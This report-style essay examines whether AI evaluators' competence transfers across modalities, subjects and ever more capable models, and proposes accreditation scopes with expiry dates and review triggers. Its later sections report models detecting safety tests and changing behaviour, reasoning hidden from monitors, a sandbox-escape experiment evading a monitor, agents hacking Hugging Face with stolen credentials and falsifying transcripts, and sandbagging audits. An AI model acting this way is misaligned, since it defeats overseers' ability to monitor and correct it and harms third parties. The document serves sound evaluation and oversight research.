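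The type of output a model produces matters as well as the type of input it receives. *UniSAFE* (2026) found that attempts to get unsafe output from GPT-5 succeeded 8.1% of the time when the output was text and 33.0% when it was an image. Subject matter can also widen the gap between modalities. When *Text2VLM* (2025) converted text datasets to include images, refusals fell most clearly in medicine.

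These studies show that safety results in text are a poor substitute for tests with images, but not that people who test text models are bad at testing image models. Much of the work looks similar, since testers still have to write the requests and decide whether each answer is a refusal.

There is some evidence of a problem in image-based tests that experience with text would not prepare an evaluator for. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examined a benchmark in which a model must judge from a picture whether an instruction is safe to follow. When the wording of safe and unsafe items differed, ten of 14 models separated them better from the text alone than from the text and picture together. When the wording was identical, so that only the picture could help, all 14 did little better than chance. An evaluator who never replaced the picture with a blank one might report that a model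 understood dangerous scenes when it was only relying on clues in the wording.

None of these comparisons includes audio. A voice assistant might mishear a medication dose or respond differently to a frightened caller than to a calm one, and results from text or images offer little basis for predicting either.

There is less evidence on languages than on images. The AI safety institutes' joint exercises found slightly weaker safeguards outside English. They used an AI judge whose errors varied by language. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most testing still takes place only in English.

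*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) compared four AI graders with human experts on simulated counselling in Japanese. On one rating scale, two of the graders gave almost the same average scores as the experts. On another, all four scored 0.9 to 1.5 points too high. The study had no English version for comparison, so it can't show whether the language caused the high scores, but it does show that a grader can be accurate on one scale and not on another when rating the same conversation.

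### From one subject to another

Results on capability carry over between subjects fairly well. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, where 1 would mean an identical order. A model that is good at mathematics is usually good at programming too. But an evaluator can't tell from a ranking whether the best model is good enough at biology to be dangerous.

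Methods, such as the use of AI graders, are harder to carry over. Several studies have compared AI graders with experts: *PRBench* (2025) for professional work, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) for scientific discovery, *InsightPro* (2026) for research ideas, *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) for research reports and *AppellateGen* (2026) for appeal judgments. Some used Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

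| Source | Experts with one another | AI graders with experts |
|---|---|---|
| *PRBench* | κ 0.59 | κ 0.54–0.61 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | κ 0.62–0.91 | κ 0.77–0.84 |
| *InsightPro* | Correlation 0.57 | Correlation 0.59 for the best grader |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 58% agreement | 68% agreement |
| *AppellateGen* | – | κ 0.45 |

In most rows of the table, the AI graders agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. This is encouraging, but where experts agree only moderately, a grader can match that level of agreement and still often be wrong. The rows also use different graders, tasks and measures, so the table can't show how one grader's performance changes from science to law.

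Several results suggest that evaluation skill may not carry over to new domains. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), AI graders reached only fair agreement with a legal expert, and even that result is uncertain because the sample was only 30 documents. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) developed written guidance for AI graders that also helped other models grade better, but it brought no consistent improvement on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. In *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which tests web applications, three AI graders agreed with one another on 86–88% of steps, while a fourth, GPT-5.2, agreed with them on only 33–39%, so a firm that chose GPT-5.2 because it had been reliable elsewhere could have got badly wrong results.

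Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, ran the best-controlled comparison. They separated the prompts of five safety benchmarks from their scorers (each a grading model with its instructions and threshold) and tested all 25 combinations of prompts and scorer on 13 open models. One benchmark's own scorer labelled 97% of answers to its prompts unsafe, while the other four scorers labelled between 12% and 45% of the same answers unsafe. Overall, changing the scorer seemed to affect results more than changing the prompts, though with 13 models this is only suggestive.

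They also checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order within each category of harm. The average correlation was 0.84 for fraud and 0.85 for adult content, but 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. An evaluator can cite agreement with other benchmarks as evidence that its fraud test works, but not that its privacy test does, even if the same staff run both tests with the same software.

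An evaluator also needs subject knowledge to check the test itself. Berriche and colleagues ran an automated check on 998 cybersecurity questions where most models disagreed with the official answer, and found that the official answer was wrong in 238. A tester without a security background would probably have marked the models wrong.

### Specialists, generalists and doctors

Papers on AI testing often recommend mixed teams. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that cybersecurity testing teams need added AI expertise, because models fail in ways that are harder to predict and explain than ordinary software bugs. *Reality Check* (2025) predicts that experts will find deep weaknesses and that members of the public will find failures experts wouldn't think of, such as cultural misunderstandings. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) says that different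 models need different mixes of testers. These claims are plausible, but none of the three papers counts what specialists and generalists found on the same system.

Research on doctors offers a more careful comparison. In the 1970s, the psychologist Arthur Elstein and his colleagues watched doctors diagnose simulated patients and found that success with one case poorly predicted success with the next. This finding, known as case specificity, suggests that diagnosis depends heavily on knowledge of the particular problem. It is one reason medical schools now examine students on many short cases instead of a few long ones.

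If evaluators resemble doctors, one good report on a coding agent is weak evidence that the next will be good, even if it also covers a coding agent. But the doctors Elstein studied worked alone and largely from memory, while evaluators work in teams, look things up and can repeat a test hundreds of times. General skills such as statistics and careful record-keeping may therefore matter more in evaluation than in diagnosis. On the other hand, AI systems change much faster than the human body, so an evaluator's knowledge might carry over even less well than a doctor's. Low agreement between performance on single cases can also be partly due to chance, because one case is a very small sample.

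### An experiment that would answer the question

A proper test would have every team evaluate every kind of system. For example, the organisers could recruit 24 teams, with six specialising in text chatbots, six in models that read images, six in voice assistants and six in agents that use tools. All the systems would do similar work for the same imaginary clinic, so that differences in subject knowledge don't affect the results. A second round could use only text chatbots and vary the subject instead.

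For each kind, the organisers would build 20 pairs of systems. The two systems in a pair would be identical, except that one would have a planted fault, such as revealing another patient's records or giving adult doses for children. Each team would get only one system from each pair, because human teams would remember the first when they saw the second. Each team would therefore test ten faulty systems and ten clean ones, without knowing which were which. *EngTrace* (2025) tested AI graders on engineering solutions in a similar way, and counted a fault as caught only if the grader flagged the altered step and not the original. The graders labelled at most about a third of the conceptual faults as errors.

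The organisers should use at least two training methods to plant faults in each kind of system, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that the training method made a big difference. If they trained all the chatbots on documents and all the agents on example conversations, they might mistake an effect of training for an effect of architecture. Independent experts should also check the clean systems for natural faults, because otherwise a team that found a real one would lose marks for it.

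Clean systems are necessary because a team could find every fault by condemning everything. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a standard measure for human checkers that takes false alarms into account:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A team that can't tell faulty systems from clean ones gets a d′ of 0. One of the chatbot teams might have these results:

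| Kind of system | Faults detected | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chatbots | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2.1 |
| Voice assistants | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1.8 |
| Models that read images | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1.1 |
| Agents | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |

By detection rate alone, this team is as good with agents as with chatbots. The false alarms show that it was mostly guessing.

Ten faults are too few to judge one team on one kind of system, since a detection rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 28 points. But pooling the results from all the teams would give 240 attempts to find a fault in a team's own speciality and 720 outside it. If teams find around 70% of faults, this would probably be enough to detect an advantage of ten points or more for specialists. Any differences in difficulty between kinds of system wouldn't bias the comparison, because specialists and outsiders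 would test the same systems.

The organisers could then summarise how well skill carries over with a formula adapted from the work of Hardy and colleagues:

T = σ²<sub>E</sub> / (σ²<sub>E</sub> + σ²<sub>EK</sub>)

σ²<sub>E</sub> is the variance in the teams' general skill, and σ²<sub>EK</sub> is the variance that arises because particular teams are better with particular kinds of system, after allowing for chance. If T were 0.9, a team that did well with chatbots would very likely do well with agents, and one accreditation might reasonably cover both. If T were 0.2, accreditors should examine each kind separately.

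A second version of the experiment could test how much of the specialists' advantage comes from the people and how much from their methods. The organisers would give every team the same written procedure and tools for each kind of system. If outsiders then did as well as specialists, that advantage would lie mainly in methods that others could copy.

Earlier exercises with human teams were too small to answer any of this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had one team search only ten models for those that were deliberately underperforming. It couldn't estimate a detection rate, partly because a team that has learned the answers can't repeat the exercise blind. The proposed experiment avoids this problem by using more teams and more systems, but if each system took half a day, each team would need 40 working days, for a total of 960 team-days. Having each team test only its own speciality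 and one other would halve this time, though the estimate of T would be less precise.

A cheap pilot could use AI agents as the evaluators, since an agent can repeat a test with no memory of the last attempt. It would show which faults were too easy or impossible to find before any human team spent time on them. The main experiment could then end with a week in which specialists teach the outsiders and everyone tests a fresh set of systems. If this teaching closed most of the gap between the two groups, accreditors could let good firms extend their scopes quickly. If it hardly helped, accreditors would have a strong reason to require a record of work on each kind of system.

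## Whether an evaluator's competence lasts as models grow more capable

An AI evaluator can keep the same staff, tasks and software all year and still stop giving valid results, because its methods no longer work on the newest models. A laboratory that measures carbon in steel doesn't normally have this problem, because steel doesn't change. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best models of early 2025 left most of its research-level problems unsolved. Twenty months later, one model solved 49 out of 50 problems in a different set of research-level physics problems. Someone who could reliably mark the earlier models' answers might not be able to mark the later model's.

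### When the model is more reliable than the answer key

The later study, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), used 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in different areas of physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields much longer. Almost all the answers were numbers or sets of numbers that would be hard to guess. Five AI agents attempted every problem once with web search and once without. With search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46.

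Astra's score was lower at first because the organisers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected the errors, all of these answers proved to be right.

An answer key with a few mistakes can be good enough for a weak model and misleading for a strong one. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, and the model never makes the same mistake as the key:

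| Out of 1,000 questions | Model that is right 60% of the time | Model that is right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, key right | 380 | 19 |
| Model right, key wrong | 30 | 49 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 1 |
| Share of disagreements in which the model is right | 7% | 71% |

An evaluator who always accepts the answer key over the model's answer will rarely be unfair to the weaker model, but will be wrong about most of the stronger model's disputed answers, reporting 69 failures when there were only 20.

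Chandra and colleagues rechecked the answer key only when the model disagreed with it, which can raise a model's score but never lower it. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, nobody would have noticed. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. A careful evaluator would therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers that match the key.

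*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) reports similar faults in older tests. Physicists audited six benchmarks, each working on questions from their own subfield. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, they examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed at every attempt. They attributed only four of these failures to the model and the other 148 to the question, answer key or grader. In one case, the grading software gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key expressed the same value as √6P/18.

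On some of the benchmarks, part of the rise in scores after the audit could have come from dropping difficult questions. The result for CMT-Benchmark, a test on the theory of materials, is more convincing because the auditors kept 49 of its 50 questions and used the same grader throughout. They repaired 29 questions, and Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Experts had written this benchmark too, so expertise in the subject doesn't guarantee a sound test.

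### Software tests that reject correct work

A computer can check whether code works by running it, so programming might seem safer. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, relied on this kind of check. Three software engineers independently reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the instructions didn't mention. For example, one test accepted only solutions with a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the instructions. In another 18.8%, the tests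 checked for features that weren't in the instructions.

The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that did perfect work but couldn't guess the hidden requirements might score only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. An evaluator could easily have mistaken the remaining gap for a limit on what models could do.

Some models passed faulty tasks because they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes. The benchmark could therefore understate or overstate a model's ability, depending on the task.

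OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, to replace SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken too. The best models were passing 80.3% of the public tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones, which was possible because some tests accepted incomplete work. An evaluator whose scope named SWE-bench Verified and who switched to SWE-Bench Pro as recommended would still have needed someone able to audit the new tasks.

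The two kinds of test require different people to settle disputes. Experienced software engineers can judge whether a bug fix works if several of them have time to study each task. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their theoretical physics problems. A firm with two general physicists could run the physics test but would not be competent to overrule its answer key.

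An accreditor could require a firm to name the people who settle disputed answers in each subject, much as a laboratory must authorise staff for specific tasks. These experts should see both solutions without knowing which came from the model, because an expert who is told that a leading model disagrees may give in too easily or refuse to give in.

### Models that recognise tests

The faults described so far concern how answers are marked, but a model may also behave differently because it knows it is being tested. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Apollo Research had already found signs that GPT-5.5 suspected it was being tested in more than half of its samples from one test.

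Suppose an agent misuses customers' data in 4% of real jobs. An evaluator who runs 100 simulated jobs has a 98% chance of seeing misuse at least once. A newer model misuses data just as often in real jobs, but it recognises three quarters of the simulated jobs and misuses no data in those. The evaluator's chance of seeing any misuse falls to 63%, though the test hasn't changed.

More realistic simulations should help, since inconsistent data can reveal to a model that it is being tested. But many evaluators have never needed the skills to build a convincing imitation of a company's systems. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, where there may be fewer signs of a test. Outside evaluators can rarely do this.

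### Models that are harder to monitor

Evaluators often read a model's actions and written reasoning to learn why it succeeded or failed, but this may become less useful as models improve. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

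*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI might erode. In December, AISI reported that oversight was eroding. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties monitoring depends on are weakening, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some had weakened faster than expected.

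凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take such a student about six minutes. An evaluator who relies on written reasoning can therefore no longer assume that a model has to write down the difficult steps. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

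In another experiment, the institute told models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Even with its safeguards switched off, this version refused in 64% of all runs, so the undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

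These tests measure what models can do when told to, not how often they do it unprompted, but they are still a good reason to recheck an evaluator's monitoring whenever it takes on a much more capable model. The accreditor could give the evaluator recordings of the new model, some with known misbehaviour, and count how many of those the evaluator identifies.

### Tools that the developer controls

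Evaluators increasingly need AI to analyse what other AI systems have done. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

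The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens. If the average was five million, one person would need about 160 working years to read them all.

METR used AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis. OpenAI didn't pay METR, but it provided free use of the model, which METR valued at roughly $400,000. It also raised METR's rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Sol's ordinary cyber safeguards interfered with the analysis until OpenAI gave METR access without them. Wijk and colleagues called this access crucial.

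Sol was also one of the models under investigation. It accounted for about 5% of the attacking agents, and an internal research model accounted for most or all of the rest. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

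The analysis agents also made ordinary mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but the work would have been impossible in six days without AI.

METR showed considerable skill in checking the evidence, and its checks did not rely on OpenAI's description of its own data. To check whether OpenAI had supplied nearly all the relevant transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

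But METR could not have done the same investigation with only its own resources. It was like a steel laboratory that has to borrow its spectrometer from the steelworks it is inspecting. The money is the easiest part to replace, since a philanthropist or a government could pay. The high rate limits and the model without safeguards would be much harder to get from anyone but OpenAI. METR could have asked to use another company's model, but OpenAI would be reluctant to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

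The most independent option would be an open-weight model run on computers that the evaluator controls. Such models are some months behind the best closed ones, so they would probably make more mistakes. An evaluator could measure the difference by inserting known events into old transcripts and counting how many each model finds. Some of these events should involve misbehaviour by Sol, to check whether Sol judges its own misbehaviour more leniently than that of other models.

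Competence in this work therefore depends partly on the evaluated party, and a scope should state this. If a line in the scope relied on a developer's model, the evaluator would have to suspend that line when the developer withdrew access, and repeat its checks when the developer replaced the model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI now looks more closely at its agents' written reasoning and use of tools. Evaluators who want to verify such monitoring will probably need even more help from AI.

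### Running out of hard tasks

To find the limit of a model's ability, an evaluator needs some tasks that the model fails. If the model completes every task, the evaluator knows only that the limit is higher. METR's time horizon, which measures task length in human working time, has this problem. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra have reached a time horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

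Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. Suppose three experts attempt each task to establish how long it takes, at $100 an hour each. A 40-hour task costs $12,000, and 50 of them cost $600,000. A year later, the evaluator would need 400-hour tasks, and 50 of those would cost $6 million. Each task would take an expert ten weeks, during which the best models' horizon would grow by more than half.

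Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Their update includes tasks far longer than those in METR's original set, but the times humans would need to complete the new tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

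The measured horizons depend heavily on the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 40 hours might really be 17 hours or 92.

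Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes on the time-horizon scale was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An evaluator that kept up with the first increase might not keep up with the second.

METR has also added tasks that require more judgement, which models still do less well. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These tasks still leave room to measure improvement, but experts have to mark them. A firm with a flexible scope could probably add longer tasks that software can check, but would need a new assessment before it replaced the software with expert judgement.

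Models are more useful for checking tests than for inventing them. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents working with a researcher who made the final judgement identified 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by engineers identified 249. Using models this way makes a large set of tasks cheaper to maintain, but evaluators still need people who can think of new ones.

*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, plans to stay current by adding dated problems from new research. It calls for checking the reference solutions and marking criteria at each update and keeping a record of every version. An accreditor could ask an evaluator for similar records to see whether it had found and corrected its own mistakes.

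### Expiry dates, triggers and measured ranges

The simplest way to deal with a scope that may lapse is to make it expire after a fixed period, such as the 12 months in Singapore's programme. Everyone knows the expiry date in advance, and nobody has to measure a model's capabilities. But if horizons grow tenfold in a year, an evaluator could spend most of that year testing models much more capable than those on which it proved its competence. To keep horizons from more than doubling before the accreditation expires, it would have to expire every 3.6 months, which would hardly leave time for the assessments.

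Reassessing evaluators when models cross a stated threshold would follow the technology more closely and spare evaluators whose field had barely changed. But somebody has to notice that a model has crossed the threshold, and an evaluator that would lose work as a result has an incentive not to check carefully. A published estimate such as METR's could start the review for every evaluator at once, though METR shouldn't then decide when its own competence needs a review.

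A measured range is the most useful of the three to a customer because it shows where the evaluator's results stop being valid. It works only for abilities that can be measured on a scale. An evaluator can say that its tasks are up to 40 hours long, but nobody has a comparable scale for how well a model hides its aims.

The best arrangement for most capability tests is probably a measured range with a trigger for review, and an expiry date in case nobody acts on the trigger. Suppose the firm that tests healthcare chatbots has hired security specialists and learned to test coding agents. One line of its new scope might look like this:

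| Part of the line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item tested | Agents built on text-based language models |
| Property | Time horizon for breaking into practice networks, at 50% success |
| Method | The firm's task set, version 3, with a named scaffold and budget |
| Range | 30 minutes to 20 hours |
| Disputed answers | Two named security specialists, who don't know which solution is the model's |
| Analysis tools | An open-weight model on the firm's own computers |
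| Review trigger | Any tested model reaches 11 hours or completes 3 of the 10 longest tasks |
| Expiry | 12 months after the last assessment |

The longest tasks in the set take a human 40 hours, but the firm can measure horizons only up to 20 hours. To locate a model's horizon, it needs a good number of longer tasks that the model mostly fails.

The trigger is well below the limit because a review takes time. UKAS, for example, asks for documents at least three months before it assesses an extension. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model with an 11-hour horizon will have a successor with a 20-hour horizon about three months later. A trigger at 20 hours would leave the firm without a valid scope while it waited for the review.

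If the best model the firm tests in January has a horizon of eight hours, then on this trend models would reach the trigger in late February and the limit in late May. With only the expiry date, the firm could keep testing until the following January, when the best models would have a horizon of about 80 hours, four times the limit.

The second part of the trigger protects against errors in the human times. If the experts who attempted the tasks were unusually slow, "11 hours" might describe work that a typical expert could finish much faster, but the firm could still tell whether a model had completed 3 of the 10 longest tasks. The firm would have to check these successes by hand, in case the model had exploited a fault in the test.

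If a model in June exceeds the range, the firm can report only that the model's horizon is more than 20 hours. That would be enough for a developer that had promised extra security above ten hours. The firm should turn down a developer that wants to show its model's horizon is below 100 hours, because the test could not show that.

The accreditor could add triggers for other kinds of failure. For example, if the specialists sided with the model in more than a fifth of disputes, the firm would have to audit its answer key. If an agent escaped the sandbox, the firm would have to stop the affected tests, as the AI Security Institute did with its riskiest cyber evaluations in August. These triggers rely on records that the firm should be keeping anyway, so the accreditor could check them without testing a model itself.

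None of this would work as well for a firm that looks for scheming, because it could not state an upper limit, and a model that had become better at hiding its aims might produce fewer signs of trouble. An early expiry date is the safest choice for such a firm. At each renewal, it should have to find aims that researchers have planted in a recent model, because success with last year's model would be weak evidence that it could succeed with this year's.
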